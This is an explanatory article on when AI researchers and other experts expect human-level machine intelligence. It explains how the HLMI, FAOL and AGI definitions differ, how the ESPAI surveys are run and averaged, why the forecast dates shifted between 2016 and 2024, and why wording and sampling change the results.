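# When experts expect human-level machine intelligence: surveys, Yann LeCun's view, and the debate about jobs

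## What human-level machine intelligence means and how experts date it

Human-level machine intelligence is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence (AI) at which machines could do the whole range of human work at least as well as people do. Researchers and company heads have predicted when it will arrive for decades. Their dates range from the next few years to the next century, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events.

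Much of the current debate concerns large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Claude, AI systems trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is among the best-known critics of the idea that LLMs will reach human level. In 2017 he said human-level AI was decades away. He has since often given shorter estimates, but he maintains his objection to LLMs.

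### HLMI, full automation of labor and AGI

The most quoted dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the project, and colleagues give the main definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Machines don't meet this definition if they need a person to operate them, if workers still do any task better, or if they cost more than the workers. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

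The survey has a parallel question about occupations. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation meets this definition. As with HLMI, the question is whether machines could do the job, even if no one uses them for it. Since jobs consist largely of tasks, HLMI should bring about FAOL or come close to it. Yet in the latest round, respondents date HLMI to 2042 and FAOL to 2098, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

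Even specialists mix these terms up. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, the reading that survey respondents were told to avoid. They also use a less demanding definition of HLMI, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which a machine could meet while being useless at a third of all professions, since it need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human."

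Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems on ten abilities worth 10% each. They deliberately leave out physical skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

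The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys roughly every month, uses a stricter definition. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

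Because definitions of AGI are so loose, people can agree on what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. This happened in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that the dispute was mostly about whether the model's behavior counted as general intelligence, not about the behavior itself. The same paper notes that no public system has passed the first level of Google DeepMind's scale, "Emerging AGI." Yet when Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 using a broad definition, 22.3% said AGI was already here, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is too small to carry much weight, but it would be odd to call those respondents wrong without knowing what they meant by AGI.

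Surgery, one of four occupations named in ESPAI's questions, shows how the definitions differ. Suppose a company builds software that reads scans, picks the right operation and talks the patient through it better than nearly any surgeon, and is equally good at every desk job. This software can be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because they don't test manual skill. It can also be AGI by LEAP's definition, if operating on people counts as physical work. It is not HLMI, because a person still has to make the incision, and for the same reason surgery is not yet fully automatable.

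If the software were given robotic hands that operated better than any person but cost three times as much as a human team, surgery would still fail the survey's test because of the price. If the machine cost half as much as the human team, surgery would immediately become fully automatable, even if no hospital owned one. HLMI may still be some way off, because there might be no robot on the market that could wire a house.

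### Capability, cost and adoption

The surgeon's case involves three dates: when a machine can do the work, when it can do so for less than a person charges, and when employers start using it. Much confusion about AI forecasts comes from mistaking one of these dates for another.

Some questions concern capability alone. For the narrower tasks in ESPAI, such as folding laundry, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. HLMI and FAOL add the condition on cost. LEAP's definition of AGI has a looser cost condition, with a ceiling of five times the human cost, so AGI could arrive while people remained cheaper for much ordinary work.

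These definitions don't cover how long adoption would take, and opinions on that delay differ widely. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the first AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. The argument for a short gap is that a capable enough AI can install itself and train staff, and the main argument for a long one is regulation.

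History offers precedents for both. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, and contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch. The comparison is uneven, though, because signing up for a chatbot takes a minute, while the factory figure includes the time owners needed to reorganize production around electric power. Replacing a hospital's surgeons would be more like electrifying a factory.

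Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 can both be right.

### How to read a timeline

In this debate, a "timeline" is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, and a useful one gives probabilities for particular years. Alexander, for example, gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. ESPAI asks each respondent for three such pairs of year and probability. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half give probabilities for three fixed years.

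Suppose a researcher answers a survey in 2026 by giving HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. A headline saying that this researcher "expects human-level AI in 2045" would leave out the 50% chance that it hasn't arrived by then, which consists of a 40% chance that it arrives between 2045 and 2090 and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The headline would also leave out the 10% chance that HLMI arrives within about four years, which a government might reasonably want to prepare for. A colleague who felt sure that HLMI would arrive between 2043 and 2047 could produce the same headline while holding a very different view.

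To combine many such answers, AI Impacts first turns each one into a curve. It fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb toward 100%. For the invented respondent a very simple member of the family comes close. If *t* is the number of years after 2026, then

probability of HLMI within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/19)

where 19 is the number of years to 2045. The formula gives 14% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090, a good match to the three answers. It also fills in years that nobody asked about: roughly 28% by 2035 and 71% by 2060. The average arrival date under this curve is about 2053, eight years after the 50% year, because the long tail of late dates pulls the average up. One limitation is that every gamma curve reaches 100% in the end, so a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come shows up as somebody who expects a very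 long wait.

AI Impacts then averages the curves for each year. A survey's "50% by 2042" therefore means that the average probability reaches one half in 2042, which may not be the year the median respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

Forecasts also carry conditions that people often leave out when repeating them. ESPAI's question about HLMI asks respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption," so those who fear a great war in the 2030s are supposed to leave it out of their estimates. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Reporting only the 2050 date omits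 the 80% condition. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the odds become even only in the late 2050s. This is rough, since medians from a group don't strictly multiply, but it is closer to what the panel said than the 2050 date alone.

### Who counts as an expert

For ESPAI, an expert is someone who has recently published at a leading AI venue. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, in 2023 the project wrote to everyone who had published at six venues and whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. These people know how AI methods work and where they fail. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents' expertise is in AI research, and that they may have no particular skill at forecasting or at judging the non-technical factors that affect progress.

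Whom a survey invites matters a good deal. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, so building general intelligence was their specialty. ESPAI's invitation list avoids that problem, but it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at the six venues. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the survey acknowledge this weakness.

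Those laboratory employees know things that nobody outside can check. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Academics who answer surveys have not seen that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what the evaluators could and could not discuss.

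AI laboratory staff also expect far more from AI than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff may expect more because they are better informed, because people who believe in fast progress apply for jobs at AI companies, or because programming is easier to automate than nursing. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of these explanations is right, and staff who own shares in their employer also have a financial stake in how AI develops.

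Economists know about how firms adopt new technology and how that affects wages and hiring. They usually forecast economic effects, and an economist's prediction that those effects will come late is not evidence that the technology itself will.

Superforecasters are generalists chosen for an accurate record on past questions, often about politics or world events. They are practiced at weighing evidence and giving probabilities that turn out about right, but most have no special knowledge of neural networks. Their record comes mainly from well-specified questions that resolve fairly soon, and it may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.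 Nobody in any of these groups has a track record on HLMI, because it has not happened yet.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems now do much of the work inside the companies that build them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase (quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while in 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report fast progress by public models on such work. The gains are clearest on tasks with checkable answers, and all the tasks are done at a computer, so they provide little evidence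 about physical work such as surgery or wiring. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also reports that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's most recent models, still fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

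## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

Since at least 1972, pollsters have asked AI researchers when they expect milestones such as human-level machine intelligence. The early polls were small and each was about a different event, so they don't show a trend. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has used nearly the same questions since 2016, which makes it the best record of how researchers' opinions have changed.

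### Early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked how many years it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Almost nobody expected it in less than twenty years, and the answers split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll as a predecessor of their own in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

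The next polls were taken at conferences on general intelligence. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 meeting of researchers trying to build AGI, about milestones such as passing the Turing test and doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Most expected human-level AI within a few decades, but they disagreed about which milestones would come first. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford and got 35 replies. The median year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2050. With samples this small, a few different attendees could have moved the result by a decade.

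In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used a looser definition of the term, which covers most professions rather than all of them. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI attendees and 2050 among the most cited authors.

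The mean of the same 170 answers was 2081, because some respondents named years that were centuries away. Both 2040 and 2081 are correct summaries of the replies, so the forecast depends heavily on how the answers are combined. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected machines to reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, less than 30 years after reaching human level.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers, when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

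Etzioni published the result under a headline saying that experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, although the fellows had answered only a question about timing. The result also conflicts with Müller and Bostrom's less than Etzioni suggested. "More than 25 years" covers every date after 2041, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 chose the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent, who expected human-level machines in 2040 and superintelligence later, could also have chosen it.

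### How AI Impacts runs its survey

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two machine learning conferences. In 2022 it used the same conferences but wrote to only a random half of their authors, because it was sharing the address list with another survey. In 2023 it wrote to all the authors and added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

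For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with invitation lists as long as ESPAI's.

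AI Impacts pays people to take its survey. Before the main 2023 mailing, it offered one small group of researchers $50, or the same amount for charity, and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the people in the unpaid group. The survey takes a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 is good pay even for a machine learning researcher. AI Impacts also sends an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

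The payment is meant to attract researchers who don't care much about the subject. Those who worry about AI may fill in a survey on its future for free, while those who find the question silly may need an incentive. For the same reason, the invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress and doesn't mention risk. People who ignore the invitation may still hold different views from those who respond, and no payment fully solves that problem.

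The software assigns each person a random selection of questions, which lets AI Impacts cover more topics without making the survey longer. In 2023, each respondent who got the questions about narrow tasks was asked about four of the 39, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The analysis of HLMI includes 1,714 people and the analysis of FAOL includes 774.

These numbers are smaller because each question went to a random subset of respondents, not because most people skipped the hard questions, as some critics have thought. According to AI Impacts, on average 96% of the people who saw one of the normal questions answered it, and even the most skipped question got an answer from 90%. Because the assignment was random, the answers of the 774 people who estimated a date for FAOL should be much like those the full 2,778 would have given, with somewhat more statistical noise.

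Each respondent is also randomly assigned to give either years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed years throughout the survey. For most milestones the fixed years are 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI the last one is 40 years ahead because of a mistake in an early round, which AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.

AI Impacts tests each new question by asking people to answer it while explaining aloud what they think it means. Once a question is in the survey, its wording hardly changes. A badly worded question from 2016 therefore stays badly worded, but comparisons over time would be of little use if the wording kept changing.

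### The dates in each round

The 50% years below are for the whole sample, with both ways of asking combined.

| Round | When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

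The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, confirms the number of respondents in the 2024 round. The two dates for that round come from Portfolio.hu's account of the report, so they deserve a little more caution than the others. AI Impacts' website wrongly calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

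AI Impacts also discarded a larger share of replies in 2024. Portfolio.hu reports that it invited 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed 472 replies, nearly a quarter, because they came from people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 response rate of 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work. Counting every address, the 2023 rate was 14%, so the fall in 2024 was slightly smaller than it looks.

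The HLMI forecast from the 2022 survey is given as 2059 in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and by Portfolio.hu, but as 2060 in the journal article by Grace and colleagues. The difference most likely comes from rounding rather than a meaningful change in the data. Grace and colleagues also describe the forecast as 37 years away, which gives 2059 when counted from 2022. But the survey ran in the summer, so counting 37 years and a few months from the middle of 2022 gives 2060. Depending on the source, the forecast changed by one or two years between 2016 and 2022, and dropped by 12 or 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

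Readers can also confuse forecast dates with waiting times. The expected wait for HLMI fell by eight years, from 45 in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so opinion about the date had shifted by only one or two years, depending on rounding.

FAOL dates are 56 to 104 years later than HLMI dates in every round, probably more because of the questions than the technology. FAOL dates also vary more between rounds. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% year for FAOL moved 28 years later, while the 50% year for HLMI barely moved. If researchers had become more pessimistic about automation, both dates should have moved.

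AI Impacts has one more route to a date, which avoids asking for one. It asks respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI, and what fraction of the distance to human level the area has covered in that time. Suppose someone has worked on computer vision for 10 years and thinks that the area has covered a third of the distance between where it stood at the start and human ability. At the same pace the other two thirds would take 20 more years:

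remaining years = years worked × (1 − fraction covered) / fraction covered

In 2023 the median projection of this kind was 19 years, against 24 years when Grace and colleagues asked directly about HLMI. The calculation assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their career, and only 17% said the first half. Allowing for acceleration would bring the date closer. But HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, and half of the projections were longer than 19 years. The rough agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, though the same people supplied both sets of guesses.

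### From individual answers to one date

ESPAI's 50% year is the year in which the average of all the respondents' fitted curves reaches one half. A common guess is that this date must be close to the average of the respondents' own 50% years. It needn't be, and two invented respondents are enough to show why. Suppose that both answer in 2026. Respondent A thinks that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 1.5 years, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 33 years. Respondent B gives 12 years, 80 years and 266 years for the same probabilities. The simplest kind of gamma curve fits both sets of answers well. If *t* is the number of years after 2026, the curves are

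A's probability = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

B's probability = 1 − 2^(−*t*/80)

and the group's probability is halfway between them:

| Years after 2026 | A | B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 24 | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| 45 | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| 80 | 99.6% | 50% | 75% |

The average of the two 50% years is 2071, 45 years from now. But the average of the two curves reaches 50% in 2050, only 24 years from now, because A is fairly sure that HLMI will have arrived by then, and B, who is very unsure, gives it a chance of nearly one in five.

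Now suppose that A's answers stay the same but B becomes more confident about the timing. B still gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 80 years, but now gives a 10% chance within 70 years and a 90% chance within 90 years. B now thinks there is almost no chance of HLMI in the next few decades, so B's curve adds almost nothing to the average during that time. A's curve alone can bring the average up to nearly 50% but not past it. The average passes 50% only after B's curve starts to rise, so the group's 50% year moves from 2050 to about 2090, even though neither respondent's own 50% year has changed.

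The effect looks extreme with only two respondents. In a sample of 1,714, the curves overlap and the average rises smoothly, so one person's confidence hardly matters. But a group's 50% year still depends on how unsure people are as well as on the dates they favor. ESPAI's date could in principle move because researchers had become less certain, even if the typical researcher's own 50% year had stayed the same.

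The minority of respondents who expect HLMI soonest have a disproportionate effect on the early end of the group's curve. In 2023, the average probability of HLMI reached 10% by 2027, four years after the survey. The average could reach 10% without many people believing that HLMI was probably close. It would have done so if a fifth of the respondents had given HLMI an even chance by 2027 and everyone else had given it no chance, though the real answers were more spread out than that.

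In 2022, AI Impacts replaced each answer of "never" with the longest time that any other respondent gave. In 2023 it used 100 million years, which produces a curve that stays close to zero over any period of practical interest. If a third invented respondent joined A and B and wrote "never" for all three probabilities, the group's 50% year would move from 24 years away to 81 years away. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of the replacement number made no difference to the 2023 results, as one would expect with a number so large.

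They also exclude incomplete answers and impossible ones, such as a lower probability that HLMI will have arrived by a later year than by an earlier one. When someone had plainly entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, such as 2033 instead of 10, the researchers corrected it. In 2023, they excluded a little under 8% of the answers about milestones in total. This suggests that some highly trained people find the format confusing, though the share isn't alarming.

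In the first round, individual answers and the group's curve gave different dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Counting 100 years from 2016 gives 2116, but the averaged curve gives 2136, the figure in the table of rounds above. Part of that difference may come from combining the two ways of asking, since only respondents who were naming years could answer "100 years." The judgment calls that Adamczewski describes can therefore matter a good deal, and two dates from the same survey may differ because of how each was calculated, without either being a mistake.

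### Two surveys between the first rounds

AI Impacts left a six-year gap between its first two rounds, and other researchers partly filled it.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018: ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI. Respondents were asked what share of the tasks that people are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of those tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068.

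Respondents thought that the hardest tenth of human tasks would take AI about as long as everything before it. HLMI requires AI to do all the tasks, so a survey about "most" or "almost all" tasks should get much earlier dates than one about every task, even from the same people. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, attendees of the specialist conference gave earlier dates than other respondents and were also less uncertain.

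The larger of the two surveys, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), took place in late 2019. Of the 2,652 researchers invited, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, 524 took part. As a group, they gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. AI Impacts found a date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the three results appear to show little change in opinion over six years.

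Zhang and colleagues changed the definition, counting machines as human-level if they could do every or almost every task that people can currently do. AI Impacts warns that this and other changes of wording make much of the 2019 data hard to compare directly with its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the last few tasks should make the date earlier, so respondents who gave 2060 for the easier target might have given a later year for ESPAI's version of HLMI. The surveys are consistent with no change in opinion, but also with researchers expecting HLMI slightly later by 2019.

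Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again, which AI Impacts hasn't done in comparing its rounds. The 50% year of this small panel moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that these researchers had come to expect slower progress. But it also doesn't support the idea that experts were already bringing their dates forward before 2020.

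A panel like this shows whether researchers have changed their minds, because it asks the same people each time. Repeated surveys of different people may give a new date simply because the respondents differ.

### What the move from 2061 to 2042 shows

Between 2016 and 2024 the 50% year for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, and almost all of that change took place in less than two and a half years. The date moved by about one year from 2016 to the summer of 2022, by 13 years between then and October 2023, and by another five by December 2024.

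The jump after 2022 is probably real. Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and found a difference for HLMI that chance would very rarely produce (*p* = 0.0001). FAOL moved 48 years in the same direction, a shift that chance would also rarely produce (*p* = 0.0052). The four extra venues can't explain the jump either, because researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the 2023 participants and had very similar opinions to the full sample.

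OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the survey can't show whether that caused respondents to change their forecasts. Stronger models, two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI, and extensive press coverage also appeared in those months. Some respondents may have changed their dates because they had studied the new systems, and others because people around them had started talking about AGI.

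Forecasts for narrower tasks suggest that mood may have played some part. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023. Researchers moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. It is odd that the forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years when forecasts for particular tasks moved so little. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since most of the tasks were expected within ten years and their dates had little room to move. But researchers also have less to base a forecast on when an event is distant and unfamiliar than when the task is folding laundry, so fairly general impressions can shift the forecast a long way.

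Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts has asked about since the start, even though they gave an earlier date for HLMI. They also gave later dates for fully automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, but an earlier one for AI researchers. The survey method partly explains the later dates for tasks. Respondents could only name a time in the future, so if those in 2016 expected a machine to manage something by 2020, those in 2023 couldn't give a date that early. AI Impacts kept such tasks in the survey even when it thought that AI had already managed them.

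The move shows that a few years of progress were enough to make researchers' group forecasts much earlier. If researchers were using evidence well, the direction of their next revision would be hard to guess, because they would already have taken account of anything that made it predictable. Two big revisions in a row toward earlier dates hint that they had been slow to react, but two revisions are very few, and both came during the same boom in AI. Extending the trend to get a date for HLMI in the 2030s would assume that the boom's effect on opinion will repeat itself.

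Agreement among researchers hasn't clearly increased. Grace and colleagues estimated the average forecast more precisely in 2023 than in 2022, but they attribute this to the larger sample. Individual forecasts remained very far apart, which means many must be badly wrong regardless of when or whether human-level machine intelligence arrives.

The 2042 estimate is also about two years old. It was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024, when 2042 was 18 years away. They had not seen any of the models released since then, and their expected wait for HLMI had changed by six years in the 14 months before they answered.

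## Why the wording and the sample change the date

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Taken literally, these forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do every job.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves. But AI Impacts divided them at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same opinions. A gap of more than 50 years in all four rounds is too large and too consistent to be chance.

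### Tasks and occupations

The two questions are almost the same. One is about "every task" and the other about "any occupation," but both use the same standard for machines and the same instructions to set aside work such as jury service and to ignore adoption.

Adamczewski gives the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| What AI Impacts asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
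| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The conflict is clearest among the people who gave probabilities. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

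The forecasts are much closer at the early end. According to Grace and colleagues, the group's chance reaches 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. At the late end they are centuries apart. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the chance reached 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL. The 2843 date is not a reliable forecast, because respondents who gave probabilities answered for no year later than 2073, and the rest of their curves is extrapolation. The 2116 date also depends partly on this extrapolation.

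Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities, including the order of the questions. People in the FAOL group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named and dated an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for FAOL. Someone who has just named the hardest job they can think of is unlikely to give an early date for all jobs. People in the HLMI group could answer without picturing any particular task.

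Some of the survey's numbers fit this explanation. Among respondents who gave years, the typical date for the last occupation moved about 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the date for FAOL about 38 years, while the date for HLMI moved only 12. This suggests that people base their FAOL date on the job they have in mind. The evidence is weak, though, because a person's dates for the last job and for all jobs should move together whatever the order of the questions. Asking a random half of the group about FAOL first would be a proper test.

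Respondents may also have thought of jobs that people want a human to hold, such as priest or nanny. The instructions rule this out, but they are easier to forget when picturing a whole occupation than when thinking about tasks in general. The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated give this idea little support. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, and few customers care whether a human wrote their software. The sciences came second, with 77. A preference for humans could matter more in the next three categories, which were healthcare practitioners (56), managers (49), and the arts, media and sport (39).

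The same answers count against another of Grace and colleagues' suggestions, that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" didn't. If it did, we would expect more respondents to have named plumbers and fewer to have named mathematicians. Many respondents seem to have named something close to their own job, perhaps because they know its difficulties best. AI has since advanced fastest in computer work.

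Some respondents probably read FAOL as a question about adoption. Grace and colleagues think this is possible, based on their experience testing the questions, and Sarma and colleagues misread it this way in a specialist report. But adoption would have to be extraordinarily slow to explain the 69-year gap by itself. Even electrification took only two to four decades to raise productivity in American factories.

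There is one real difference in the wording. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people in the FAOL group could allow for, say, a world war. A rough calculation shows how likely they would have to think such a disruption was. The mean chance that respondents gave to HLMI within 40 years was 55%, and the mean chance they gave to FAOL within 50 years was 25%. If the condition were the only difference between the questions, then

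chance that science continues undisrupted × 55% ≤ 25%

and that chance could be at most about 45%. The average respondent would have to believe that a disaster big enough to stop HLMI was more likely than not. Few AI researchers talk as though they believe this, so the condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The most likely causes of the gap are therefore the order of the questions and confusion between what machines will be able to do and when people will adopt them, though nobody has shown how much each contributes. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for generations, including two after AI has taken over AI research. This objection makes 2116 very hard to defend as a forecast of what machines will be able to do. But 2047 may be too early, because people who don't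 picture particular tasks may overlook the hardest ones, which HLMI also requires machines to do.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The date also depends on whether respondents give a number of years or a probability. In 2023, the group that gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI put that point 17 years away, in 2040. The group that gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

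The forecasts for retail salespeople show the same effect. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do the job better and more cheaply, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. It asked other respondents how likely this was by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. If the wording made no difference, only about half of the first group should have named 2043 or earlier.

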